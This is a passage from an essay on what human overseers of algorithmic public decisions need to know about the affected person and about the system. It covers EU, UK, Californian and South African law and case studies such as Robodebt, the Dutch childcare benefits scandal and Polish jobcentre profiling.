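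More data can also make a score more individual, at least in the sense of more detailed. Suppose a county's model uses ten yes-or-no facts about each family. These can divide families into at most 1,024 groups, so in a county with 5,000 reported families, each family may share its group with a handful of others. Twenty such facts allow over a million groups, and most families will be alone in theirs. The model then has to estimate a family's risk from families that resemble it in only some respects. An experienced official does much the same from memory, usually with fewer families to draw on.

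So the mother can't complain that the model used too little detail if it used more than the official would have. She may still have a complaint on Eidelson's account, which depends on which facts the county considered. The Swedish employment algorithm relied heavily on facts about a jobseeker's postcode, from which you can learn little about what she has done with her life. A hundred more facts about the neighbourhood would make the prediction more detailed but no more based on what she has done. Adding a single field for a training course she completed last month would base it more on her own actions.

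Eidelson's view also implies that leaving out a fact about someone's group can lead a decision-maker to misread the rest of the file. If bias has lowered some applicants' grades or references, an admissions officer who ignores race will underestimate what those applicants achieved. Similarly, if neighbours report poor families to the county more readily than rich ones for the same behaviour, three reports are weaker evidence against a poor mother than against a rich one. To judge what the poor mother has done, an official has to know how the reports in her file come about, which is closer to knowing the system than to knowing the person.

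### What acquaintance adds

The weakest part of the argument is the claim that only someone who knows a person can treat them as an individual. If the duty is to consider relevant and reasonably available facts, a stranger can fulfil it by reading a good file and making phone calls.

The best case for knowing the person affected comes from writers who value empathy. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together? Human oversight as means to achieve fairness*, describe empathy as the ability to understand and react to other people's emotions and circumstances. They argue that it can make decisions fairer by bringing in context. In their example, a teacher talks to a student who keeps doing badly in exams, rather than assuming laziness, and learns that the student has an undiagnosed health problem or looks after younger siblings at home. The teacher can then offer a later deadline, a different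 kind of assessment or tutoring.

The teacher got these facts by asking. A stranger who asked the same questions might have got the same answers, though a student is more likely to tell someone she trusts about problems at home. Knowing the student therefore helps a teacher learn some facts, but the facts themselves justify the later deadline. A teacher who had known the student for years and never asked would have had less information to base the decision on.

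Empathy may also matter even when it doesn't change the decision. The mother might want the official to grasp what it was like to lie in hospital and worry about who was making breakfast. That is reasonable, but hard to demand of an official with forty cases a day. Corrêa and colleagues also distinguish empathy from fairness, since fairness includes applying consistent standards to everyone.

Knowing someone for a long time can even make it harder to treat them fairly. An official who dealt with a father during the worst year of his life may keep judging him by that year, while a newcomer would give more weight to the two years without trouble since then. On Eidelson's account, the newcomer treats him with more respect.

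However, the county decides what is "reasonably available" to the official when it gives her ten minutes and a one-page summary. It could easily meet the standard by giving her almost nothing to consider. To have any force, the duty must also require the agency to give its staff the time, the telephone number and the authority to find out what a fair decision depends on.

### "Without regard for persons"

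An older tradition holds that officials should not know the people they decide about, or should act as if they didn't. The early twentieth-century German sociologist Max Weber described modern bureaucracy as rule by officials who apply calculable rules "without regard for persons". He was contrasting this with officials who served their friends and social superiors first, so the phrase is less heartless than it can sound. Under impersonal rules, a mother who once quarrelled with the official's sister gets the same decision as a mother who sings in the official's choir.

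Impersonal rule can take account of people's circumstances. A rule can provide that a family qualifies for help when a parent is in hospital, and an official can apply it to friends and strangers alike. She may not let it matter who the parent is, beyond the facts the rule makes relevant. To that extent, Weber's official and Eidelson's are compatible. They differ over facts that no rule mentions, where Eidelson's official must still consider any relevant evidence of the mother's own choices and Weber's has no rule to apply.

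Kind acts by caseworkers carry a risk of partiality. In one case that researchers documented, a Danish caseworker registered a cannabis user as on sick leave, which gave the client a chance of treatment that the rules did not strictly allow. Another cannabis user whose caseworker found him rude would probably have had to send two job applications a week.

Suppose an agency cuts the benefits of anyone who misses a deadline, and 100 clients miss it for equally good reasons. Their caseworker excuses 40 of the 50 she knows well and 10 of the 50 she hardly knows. Compared with applying the rule strictly, she has spared 50 people and harmed none, but 30 more would have kept their benefits if she had known all 100 well. Cutting everyone's benefits would be a perverse way to make her treatment equal. If the excuses were good, the agency should write them into the rule, or at least make her ask all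 100 clients why they were late.

Officials who look beyond the rules also judge character. In the stories that Maynard-Moody and Musheno collected, frontline workers often began by deciding who somebody was and what they deserved. Officials help clients who seem to be trying hard but not those who seem to be exploiting the system. A client's real effort is the kind of evidence that Eidelson thinks an official should weigh. But the official judges that effort by the client's manners, accent and dress, and by her own beliefs about similar people, so a client who is too depressed to look eager may seem lazy.

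Group membership can distort such judgments too. In the bail study, judges who had just dealt with a serious violent crime by someone on pretrial release then released fewer non-white defendants, but about as many white defendants as before. The judges mostly had only a written report to go on, so this is evidence of stereotyping by near strangers, not of favouritism towards acquaintances. Knowing more about each defendant might have reduced it. Closeness can replace a stereotype with facts about the person, but it can also give the official a reason to favour her.

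Human discretion sometimes treats people more equally than a model would. In Allegheny County, following the score alone would have produced a wider gap in investigation rates between Black children and other children than the workers' decisions did. A model applies the same formula to every family, but its inputs include what earlier officials wrote down. If an official entered "uncooperative" out of irritation after a quarrel, the model will give that entry the same weight as a justified one.

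### The price of being known

Arguments for knowing the affected person tend to treat it as a benefit to them, but it also has a drawback for them, because it involves collecting information about them. *The Use of Algorithmic Systems by Public Administrations* describes how the growth of welfare programmes led to more registration and data collection, because the state had to establish who was eligible for student grants, social security or health care. It quotes Peeters and Widlak: "knowing your citizens has never been more important". An official who meets clients in person also collects information, often more intimate than what a database holds.

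To get credit for the aunt's help, the mother has to explain why the aunt is there. If the mother is in hospital for an operation, this may be only slightly awkward. If she is in hospital because of depression or a violent partner, she has to disclose that to an office that can take her son away. She can't know how the official will react, or who will read the note in three years. The note might also become an input to a later score, so a fact she disclosed to explain one bad week could count against her in a year when nothing is wrong.

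Getting to know a family can also be the intrusion that oversight was meant to prevent. The Colorado teams left about 70% of reported families alone, and many of those families never learned of the report. If the county had to know each family before deciding whether to investigate, child protection would have to contact all of them. A family with nothing to hide may be better off with an official who decides quickly from a file.

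These burdens fall unevenly. A parent who can pay for a childminder during a hospital stay doesn't have to discuss her health with the county. People who depend on public services are asked about their drinking, relationships and spending far more often than people who don't, and a duty to know the affected person would add to those questions.

Needing a particular official's understanding also makes a client dependent on that official's goodwill, which a client who can point to a rule doesn't need. Dependent clients have a reason to stay on good terms with the official, and this is apparently why the people whom Zacka turned away when they came for help with their fuel bills mostly kept their anger to themselves. If the understanding official retires, the client has to start again with someone who sees only a file full of exceptions.

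### Being heard instead

The county can provide many of the benefits of being known, with less loss of privacy, by letting the affected person say what she thinks matters and requiring an official to listen and answer. The mother then decides how much of her life to tell the county about. She might mention the hospital and leave out the diagnosis.

The legal scholar Melanie Fink's account of human oversight fits this idea. According to Leiden University's *Human in the loop*, Fink distinguishes roles oriented towards outputs, process and accountability, and thinks that oversight works best when an organisation fixes its goals in advance and gives people tasks they can do well. In the county office, an official with an output role would look for wrong scores, one with a process role would give the mother a hearing, and one with an accountability role would answer for the decision. One person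 might have all three roles, but she might not do them all well.

Fink thinks that humans are not very good at checking the accuracy of an algorithm's outputs, but that they can provide the "ear" to which affected people are entitled. The evidence for the first claim is strong. Most of the bail judges made worse predictions than their algorithm, and the radiologists gained nothing on average from seeing the AI's estimates. The second claim is plausible but much less tested. Officials can certainly listen, but Zacka's sympathy wore out before noon on his first day, so they may not listen well late on a busy afternoon.

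A hearing also addresses a complaint that greater accuracy would not resolve. *Binary Governance* argues that only individual rights can fully address concerns about dignity and about whether an algorithm's reasoning is legitimate. It separates these from concerns about consequences such as error and bias. An audit might establish that the county's model is accurate and treats all groups alike, but it would not give the mother a chance to tell anyone about her own case.

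For a hearing to be more than a courtesy, several things have to happen:

1. The official tells the mother what the county is considering and what the main reasons are.
2. The mother says what is wrong or missing.
3. The official checks what she can, for example by calling the school or the hospital.
4. She makes the decision, and is free to depart from the score.
5. She explains what she made of the mother's points, including any she rejected.

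The last of these is the easiest to leave out. An official can listen kindly, approve the visit that the score recommended and never tell the mother whether the aunt made any difference. The mother may still feel better afterwards. In-Mind reports that people are more comfortable with AI-based decisions when a human is involved, although there is limited evidence that human oversight reduces the risks. Holding a hearing that cannot change anything would exploit that comfort. Requiring the official to answer the mother at least leaves a record that somebody else can compare with the decision.

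A hearing still requires the official to know something about the system. The official needs to know what went into the score to tell the mother what she has to respond to. When she mentions an old arrest and says she was never charged, the official has to know whether the model used the arrest. If it didn't, correcting the record is worthwhile but doesn't justify lowering the risk estimate.

The mother can also add to that knowledge. Suppose the official reads out that there were six earlier reports, and the mother says there were only three. She may be mistaken, or she may have found a software fault that counts every report twice. She doesn't know how the model works, but she knows her own history better than anyone relying on the database. A county that collected such corrections from many hearings could discover a fault that no single official would have recognised.

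Hearing from the people affected before acting does not suit every decision. If the report had been about violence, a call to the parents might give one of them time to hide an injury or frighten the boy into silence, so the county might have to visit first and listen afterwards. The decision also affects the boy, whose interests may conflict with his mother's. He is seven and may want to protect her, so someone has to find out how he is without relying on him to argue his own case. A teacher who has known him for a year may do that better than any formal hearing.

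Articulate people also do better at hearings. A mother who is confident, fluent in the official's language and used to dealing with offices will use her five minutes better than one who isn't. The official has to decide whom to believe, so her ideas about who deserves help affect hearings too. Interpreters, advocates and a standard set of questions can reduce these differences but cannot remove them. However, the same differences affect how well an official gets to know people over time, where they are harder to see.

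Whether the listener has to be human depends on what the hearing is for. A chatbot could ask the mother for missing facts, record them and pass them on, more patiently than a tired official would. Leiden University's *Do we need a right to a human explanation?* (2025) describes a similar distinction that Fink makes about explanations. An explanation from a machine might be enough if the aim is to let people challenge a decision, but it isn't a solution if people are suffering from a lack of empathy and dignity.

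That distinction is persuasive, but it leaves open how much a human voice is worth when the person speaking has no time and no power. The claimed right to a human decision leaves the same question open. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, notes that European law has embraced the idea and American law is moving the same way, though no jurisdiction has defined it precisely. A mother might reasonably choose a machine that passed her full account to someone able to act on it over an official who nodded and forgot it.

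## What the law requires an overseer to know

Legal duties about oversight mostly fall on organisations. If the official in the county office knows too little to check a score of 17, she has usually broken no law herself, but the county that gave her the job may have. Some laws concern what she must understand about the model, others concern what she must have read or heard about the family, and a few could cover both.

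### The AI Act: capacities and limitations

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the developer of a high-risk system to supply it in a form that lets overseers "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations", notice malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and disregard or reverse it. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority".

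The official could meet this standard without knowing anything about the boy. Article 14 allows her to set a score aside in any situation, so she could act on news of the aunt, but neither article requires her to look for it. "Competence" might include expertise in child protection, although the Act's preamble specifically mentions AI literacy. The Act comes closest to requiring knowledge of the individual case in its rule for software that identifies people from a distance, for example by their faces. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. They must examine the images closely, but they don't need to know anything else about the person.

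These articles do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* made it law in July 2026. The articles will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems listed in the Act's Annex III, which according to the National Law Review include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. They will apply to AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028.

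Systems already in use before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. A European welfare office could therefore run an unchanged benefits score until then, and a private employer with an unchanged hiring tool might never have to comply. A child protection score might not be covered at all, because Annex III lists systems that assess eligibility for public benefits but does not name child protection screening.

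Until then, the main duty concerning staff knowledge is the AI literacy duty in Article 4, which has applied since February 2025. It originally required organisations to ensure, as far as they could, that staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Since July 2026 they need only take measures to support its development, and they don't have to "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". A county could meet this duty by sending the official on a course, even if it learned afterwards that she still thinks 17 means near-certain danger.

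### The GDPR: all the relevant data

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. When an organisation relies on the exception for contracts or the one for consent, it must at least let the affected person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

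The article doesn't specify what the human has to know. Under guidelines that European data protection authorities finalised in 2018, a reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. If the person contests the decision, this includes "any additional information provided by the data subject". So if the mother contests a decision and mentions the aunt, the reviewer has to take the aunt into account. The guidelines are less clear about whether the reviewer must look for facts that nobody has offered.

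The reviewer could comply without understanding the model by putting the score aside and deciding from the file and the mother's account. Complying is harder if she uses the score, because she can't weigh it properly without knowing what it means. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* adds that a reviewer can lose the necessary knowledge over time, because she stops practising the task once the AI does it. The organisation still has a human reviewer, but she may no longer be able to tell when to step in.

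Article 22 restricts only solely automated decisions, so organisations can avoid the restriction by giving a human real involvement. The knowledge regulators demand of overseers is mostly used to test whether an organisation has done this. The EU's Court of Justice limited this option in 2023, in a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA. It held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on that score when it accepts or refuses a customer. By the same reasoning, if an office almost always follows its model's output, that output may legally count as the decision, regardless of what the staff have read.

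### Health insurers and the individual patient

American health insurers often decide whether a treatment is medically necessary before they agree to pay for it. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, regulates their use of AI and other software for this. Software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues involved, may decide that a treatment isn't necessary. The reviewer must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual clinical circumstances.

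This is a more definite requirement to know the person than any in the European texts, but the knowledge is second-hand. The reviewer relies on the record and on what the treating doctor reports, and does not have to meet or telephone the patient. The law also requires expertise in the kind of case, since a skin specialist may not be competent to judge a request for heart surgery.

A reviewer could do what the statute requires of her without knowing how the software works, or even that the insurer uses any. The statute assigns duties concerning the system to the insurer, such as periodically reviewing its performance and letting regulators inspect it. This leaves a gap if the software determines what the reviewer sees. If it summarised a 200-page record in one page and left out a failed earlier treatment, she might consider everything in front of her and still miss the fact that mattered.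 Knowing that the software tended to drop older entries would give her a reason to open the full record.

SB 1120 also requires the software to use the patient's own clinical information and forbids it from basing its determination "solely on a group dataset". The clause clearly rules out a tool that allows everyone with a broken hip 14 days in a nursing home because that is the average. The clause is less clear about a model that is trained on a million patients and then given this patient's record, since every prediction about an individual draws on other people's cases. Such a model probably complies if the patient's own details can change the result.

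Maryland adopted similar requirements for insurers' software in 2025, including the one about group data. An Arizona law that took effect in July 2026 requires a medical director to individually review each denial based on medical necessity and to exercise independent medical judgement.

These laws mainly address refusals. California lets software approve treatment without a doctor, which is sensible if the main danger is that an insurer will save money at a patient's expense. A child protection agency could not easily pick one outcome that needs no review, because a needless visit and a missed one can both do harm.

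### Britain: meaningful involvement and the duty to inquire

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but later loosened its version of Article 22. Since 5 February 2026, organisations have been able to make most significant decisions by automated means alone, with tighter limits where they use sensitive data such as health records. *Decision making machines?*, by the barristers Lewin and Clapp (2026), lists the safeguards that Article 22C requires for these decisions. The organisation must tell people about the decision and enable them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

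Article 22C does not state what the person who intervenes has to know. The mother's right to make representations implies that this person will learn something about her, namely what she chooses to tell them. The wording does not require them to understand the model. The law defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement", and anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. The law does not define the phrase further.

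Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights addressed the question in a report published on 14 September 2026, though its recommendations are not law. According to *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026), the committee wrote that the "mere presence" of a human is not enough, and that a reviewer should be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view not simply shaped by the system's output. To be independent in this sense, the official needs some other basis for a view, such as the teacher's call or an examination of the model's inputs. "Informed" could cover either. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, would add the power and time to act, and says control depends partly on understanding relevant failure modes.

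An older rule is more demanding, at least for public bodies. In 1976 the education secretary tried to force the council in Tameside, near Manchester, to go ahead with comprehensive schools, and the House of Lords ruled against him. Lord Diplock's speech in that case is the source of the Tameside duty, under which a decision-maker must ask the right question and "take reasonable steps to acquaint himself with the relevant information" needed to answer it. The information required depends on the question, so the duty can extend to any kind of knowledge.

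The law often requires an overseer to know about the person affected. *The Tameside Duty Under the Adults At Risk Policy* (Kumar-Banerjee, 2026) discusses *R (AH and IS) v Home Secretary*, an immigration detention case that suggests the home secretary has a more onerous duty of inquiry when a detainee may have a severe mental illness. An official who fully understood a detention algorithm could still breach that duty if she never asked about the detainee's health.

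Samiul Huq has argued that the duty also covers what an official knew about the system. The law firm Browne Jacobson's *AI in local decision making* similarly warns that a council may struggle to defend a decision if it can't explain the source, relevance or quality of the key inputs. On this reading, the official who relies on the 17 without asking whether the model has counted a report twice has failed to inform herself about something relevant, just as she would have if she had ignored the teacher's note. The argument is persuasive where someone has already reported a fault, but weaker where nothing has visibly gone wrong, because it may be reasonable to trust a system that the county has tested.

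Equality law supports the same conclusion. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled on South Wales Police's use of live facial recognition, in a case brought by Ed Bridges. An officer checked each match before the police acted on it, but the court held that the force had breached its equality duty because it had never tried to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The court did not accept the manufacturer's secrecy about details of the training data as an excuse. An authority can therefore break the law through ignorance of the system even if a human checks every case. The duty lay with the force, and no individual officer had to know the error rates.

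*Judicial Review of Public Data Gaps* considers whether Tameside could also help people challenge public bodies that fail to collect data about their own processes. A county that never recorded what happened after its officials overrode the score might be open to such a challenge. The Supreme Court judge Lord Sales (2025) predicted in a speech that judicial review of automated decisions would fill gaps between regulatory regimes, partly by giving public bodies guidance in advance.

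The duty requires only reasonable steps, and a public body largely decides for itself how far to inquire. In a 2014 case about where to rebury Richard III, the High Court held that judges should intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought its inquiries sufficient. One phone call to the school might therefore be enough.

The other limit concerns whose knowledge counts. In a 2005 case about a ban on the herbal remedy kava, the Court of Appeal rejected the idea that a minister automatically knows whatever civil servants know. If the same principle applied in the county office, an analyst's discovery of the double counting would not count as the official's knowledge until somebody told her.

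### What would count as proof

Each of these rules would produce different records, but an agency could keep good records under any of them and still have a poor overseer.

| Rule | Records that would support compliance | What they would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Instructions for use, training records, results of tests on the system's known faults | Whether overseers look at anything beyond the score |
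| GDPR, Article 22 | A log of what the reviewer opened, any facts the person added, the reasons for the decision | Whether the reviewer understood the score she weighed |
| California's SB 1120 | The reviewer's licence and specialty, the patient's record, reasons that refer to it | Whether the software steered the reviewer |
| UK GDPR, Article 22C | Notices, representations, replies, and how often reviewers changed a decision | What the reviewer knew |
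| Tameside duty | Notes of the inquiries made before the decision, and why they stopped there | Whether the information was right |

Written reasons are the weakest of these records. The Douglas County screeners made true criticisms of their model after making up their minds, and in a log those criticisms would have looked like careful oversight. Review times are better evidence that a file wasn't read than that it was. A reviewer who closed a long medical file after eight seconds didn't read it, but one who kept it open for ten minutes may have been doing something else.

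The World Economic Forum article proposes that oversight rules require a demonstrated ability to override the system, which an agency could test. Suppose a county has the official review copies of 40 closed cases. In 20, duplicate reports have inflated the score. In the other 20, the model has calculated the score correctly, but the caller's note contains a fact that should change the decision. If she catches the problem in 16 of the first group and 4 of the second, the county has decent evidence of the competence that Article 26 requires, and a warning that she doesn't weigh all the relevant data. The opposite result would suggest that she reads cases well but trusts the software too much.

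Such a test is imperfect because people try harder when they know someone is testing them, and the county can only plant errors it has already thought of. It would still be much better evidence than a certificate of attendance, and it would address Green's doubt that people can do what oversight policies require.

### South Africa's relief grant

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant is a large-scale test of these ideas. The government introduced it in May 2020 for adults without enough to live on, and about 8 million people now receive R370 a month. The social security agency, SASSA, runs two automatic checks on claims. One searches government databases for signs of other income, such as tax, student aid and unemployment insurance records. The other adds up the month's deposits in the applicant's bank account and refuses anyone above R624. The software is much simpler than a modern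 AI system, so its faults are easier to see.

Suppose a woman's brother sends her R700 for their mother's medicine, and she loses the grant because the check of her bank account counts the money as hers. An official who knew that the system counts every deposit would know to ask what the money was for, but only the family could tell her. An official who had heard about the medicine would see that the refusal was wrong, even if she knew little about the software. Neither official could have corrected the decision on appeal, because the regulations barred applicants from relying on new evidence.

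The High Court in Pretoria declared both checks unconstitutional in January 2025. The judge, Twala (2025), found in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* that the government kept using databases it knew were out of date. The bank check ignored what a deposit was for, and some applicants shared an account with relatives. SASSA itself had called the check a blunt instrument in its reports. Twala concluded that the state was using these barriers to keep the number of recipients down and save money.

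People inside the institution knew the system, but their knowledge didn't protect anyone. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the missing element was a fitting intention to reduce the harm. The knowledge did matter in court, where it made the checks harder to defend than if the government had honestly believed its databases were accurate.

The government's defence deserves some weight. The Treasury argued that no other method could prove income as reliably for so many people, and the department responsible called the bank check "one of the most effective and accurate mechanisms", as Daily Maverick (2026) reports. In March 2023, 14 million people applied and SASSA approved 8.3 million. If an official had spent five minutes on each of the 5.7 million applications that were not approved, the work would have taken about 3,000 full-time staff a month. Kamolane-Kgadima and Matizirofa (2026) argue in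 *Flawed Sassa grant algorithms deepen inequality and violate constitutional rights* that without human review the checks miss the context of informal livelihoods. That seems right, but a five-minute review would not reveal much of that context either.

Twala's order defines income as money received regularly from work, business or investments, strikes down the two checks, lets people apply in person, and allows new evidence on appeal. The first two changes correct the rule for everyone, while allowing new evidence lets an individual explain a particular deposit. Twala did not order a human review of every claim, and objected to giving officials "unfettered discretion" when the two checks disagreed, although the judgment records that the bank check took precedence. The legal scholar Mark Gaffley, in Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026),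 takes the ruling to mean that automated decisions are not unlawful in themselves, but that the state has to monitor them.

The size of the problem is uncertain. The applicants relied on a 2021 report that estimated that about 35% of eligible people, or 4.5 million of 13 million, were wrongly refused the grant. That estimate was based on the age of the unemployment data and how often people change jobs, and it predates the rule that made the bank check decisive. *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports that, on appeal, the applicants cited a 33% database error rate and the rejection of 99% of appeals by people refused the grant, which they called a "massive red flag". The 99% figure can't show that the original refusals were right, because nearly all appeals will fail if new facts are excluded, whether or not the first decision was correct.

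AllAfrica reported that Twala gave the government leave to appeal because the case was complex and serious. The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026 and reserved judgment. At the hearing, the Treasury warned that expanding the grant could cost up to R139 billion a year, and judges asked whether online-only applications shut out people without phones (Damons, 2026, *South Africa*). The court had still not ruled by 25 November (Damons, 2026, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*). An appeal normally suspends a High Court order in South Africa, so applicants can't yet count on the new rules. But the government conceded in the High Court that its appeal process was too narrow, so the woman may eventually get to explain her brother's R700 even if the court allows the bank check.

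## Who should hold which knowledge

In South Africa, the agency knew that its income checks were crude, and the applicant knew what her brother's R700 was for, but the appeal rules prevented the two facts from being considered together. Any organisation that uses an AI system to decide about people can run into the same problem. No single overseer will know everything, so the organisation has to give each kind of knowledge to someone who can use it. The right person depends on the error, because anyone who looks at the right file can see some errors, while others appear only across a year of decisions.

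### Six errors and where they show

| Error | Example from the county | Where it shows | Who could catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A missing fact about one person | An aunt has moved in | In one case | The affected person, the teacher, an official who asks |
| A wrong record | The file lists six earlier reports, but there were three | Both: in one case to someone who knows the truth, across many if a software fault is the cause | The affected person, an official with the original documents, a data analyst |
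| A wrongly chosen target | The model predicts removal within two years, but the official needs to know about danger this week | Both: one case can reveal the mismatch, but measuring its effect takes many | Frontline staff, developers, researchers |
| Bias against a group | Neighbours report poor families more readily, so their scores are too high | Only across many | A team with data on groups and outcomes |
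| Decline after conditions change | Teachers start reporting through an app, and the number of reports doubles | Only across many | A monitoring team, perhaps after a hint from frontline staff |
| An unlawful rule | The county scores families on reports that the law required it to delete | Both: every affected file contains the fault | Lawyers, tribunals, people who advise claimants |

Bias is hard to see in a single case because a biased score can still be right about a particular family. Suppose 1,000 rich families and 1,000 poor families all have a score of 17, and without a visit harm would follow in 500 of the rich families but only 350 of the poor ones. The model overrates the danger in poor families, but an official who knew everything about one poor family could tell only whether the score was right for that family. An analyst with every score the county has produced would have the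 opposite problem, because the scores would not reveal the aunt.

People outside the agency can sometimes see both the person affected and the system. In *Rethinking the Loop*, Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban (2025) want recipients and their advocates, agency staff, and developers involved in overseeing AI in public benefits. They point out that advocates can supply facts about an individual and spot broad trends. A legal aid lawyer with thirty clients may notice that eleven of them received the same odd letter, while each client thinks it is a mistake in their own case.

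### Robodebt

Anyone could have found the fault in Australia's Robodebt scheme by looking at a single file. From 2015 to 2019, the government used tax data to look for people who had been overpaid social security. The tax data showed a person's annual earnings, but the law based benefits on fortnightly earnings, so the software divided the annual figure by 26.

Take a student who earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half a year, lost the job, and then claimed benefits for the other half, correctly reporting that she earned nothing. The software averaged her annual income of A$13,000 over the whole year and assumed she earned A$500 every fortnight, including the thirteen when she had no work. It treated her reports as false and calculated a debt. To get rid of the debt, she had to find payslips that might be several years old.

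In the table's terms, Robodebt was an unlawful rule that created wrong records. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in July 2023, called it "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, claimed from some 433,000 people.

Under Robodebt, officials knew less about the people affected than they had before. Previously, staff who noticed a mismatch would usually check pay records or ask the employer. Robodebt dropped that step and left the work to recipients, which was a major reason it promised such large savings.

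They knew much more about the system. In 2014, lawyers in the social services department advised that averaging income in this way did not fit the legislation, but the proposal that ministers approved the next year left out this advice. In 2017, Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, reported the errors she was seeing in writing to the head of the department that ran the scheme. That year, Terry Carney, a member of the appeals tribunal, began to rule that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal, which kept his reasoning out of the published case law, and it continued to raise debts from averages until late 2019.

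In each individual case, the important gap was in knowledge of the person. An official who had seen the student's payslips could have cancelled her debt. Some people did know what was wrong with the scheme as a whole, but they had no power to stop it, and those with that power did not act. An organisation that fills in the last column of the table therefore also has to name who can suspend the system when someone finds an error.

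### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch scandal combined several errors. The tax authority paid parents an allowance towards childcare, and for more than a decade it reclaimed the money from many who had done little or nothing wrong. If a parent with a €10,000 allowance could not show that she had paid the last €500 of her own share of the costs, she might have to repay the full allowance. From 2013, the authority also used a model that scored applications for risk based partly on whether the applicant had Dutch nationality.

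Staff then checked the highest-scoring applications by hand. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), they received no information about why an application had scored highly. They had the parent's documents, so they knew more about the person than about the system. A reviewer in that position may well take the selection as a sign of fraud and keep looking until she finds a small mistake, such as a missing signature. If she looks harder at foreign parents, she will find more mistakes among them, and a model that learns from her findings will select more of their applications for review.

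As the table indicates, a reviewer could not have found this bias in one file. But finding it didn't require thousands of files either, because nationality was on the list of inputs. The Dutch data protection authority ruled in 2020 that using nationality this way was discriminatory. The table omits the design documents, where a careful reader can find some biases, most unlawful rules and most wrongly chosen targets before the system has scored anybody.

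The repayment rule was a different kind of failure, because officials could see how harsh it was in any single case. In its December 2020 report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"), the parliamentary committee blamed ministers, parliament and the administrative courts as well as the tax authority. The highest administrative court had accepted the all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019, so until then an official who thought it unjust would have had the case law against her. In March 2017, Sandra Palmen, one of the tax authority's own legal advisers, wrote that the authority had wronged a group of parents and should compensate them, but her superiors did not follow her advice.

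In the selection of cases, the important gap was in officials' knowledge of the system. In the repayments, parents had often explained their circumstances and sent proof, but officials disregarded both. Parliament's second inquiry, in 2024, was titled *Blind voor mens en recht*, "Blind to People and the Law".

Robodebt and the Dutch scandal prove that an organisation can ignore good knowledge, but they don't show how often that happens, because parliaments and governments order inquiries when warnings have failed. If a caseworker reports a fault and the agency fixes it within a week, there is no inquiry.

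### Polish jobcentres

A more routine case comes from Poland, where software in jobcentres sorted unemployed people from 2014 to 2019 into three profiles that determined what help they could get. The software took eight answers from existing records, and a counsellor filled in sixteen more during an interview. People in the third profile, about a third of the unemployed, lost access to most training and job programmes. Counsellors could change the profile if they disagreed with it.

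Counsellors hardly ever changed a profile. *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, cites early ministry figures showing that 49.3% of counsellors had changed a profile at least once, but that they had changed only 0.58% of all profiles. The share of profiles changed stayed below 4% over the life of the tool. Satisfaction with the tool is unlikely to explain this, since GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019) reports that 44% of jobcentre staff told an official evaluation that it was useless in their everyday work.

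In *How Context Matters*, Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) identifies four types of factor that shaped this oversight: policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. The earlier fieldwork contains examples that fit each.

The policy treated the unemployed as likely cheats. The ministry advised counsellors to hide the list of possible answers from the unemployed, and it refused to publish the scoring formula until a court ruled against it in 2016. Nobody could appeal against a profile, and some of the people interviewed did not know they had one.

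In 2014, there were on average 234 unemployed people per counsellor. That December, the average interview took 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each question the counsellor had to ask. In 2015, 69% of interviews took four minutes or less. Many interviews took place in shared offices where other people could listen, which is a poor setting for questions about health.

Some counsellors only read the questions aloud, some put them into plainer words, and some skipped those they thought they could answer themselves. According to GISWatch, staff also differed in how they used the result, with many treating the computer as the final decision-maker and others treating its result as one part of a broader assessment.

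The software made it harder for counsellors to change a profile than to accept it. They could accept a profile without explanation, but to change one they had to type a justification, and the software displayed a green warning that it recorded every change.

The counsellors had formal authority, and about half had used it at least once, but they lacked the time to learn much about the person and a way to disagree without extra work and scrutiny. Universiteit Leiden (2026) summarises a chapter in which Melanie Fink sorts the AI Act's oversight requirements under three headings: the overseer's authority, comprehension of the system and working environment. In Poland, a bad working environment seems to have made most of the counsellors' authority unusable in practice. This would be more certain if someone had compared offices with 100 clients per counsellor to offices with 300.

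The 0.58% also understates how often counsellors disagreed. *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) found that staff worked around the algorithm without openly correcting it, much as caseworkers in Ontario did with their software.

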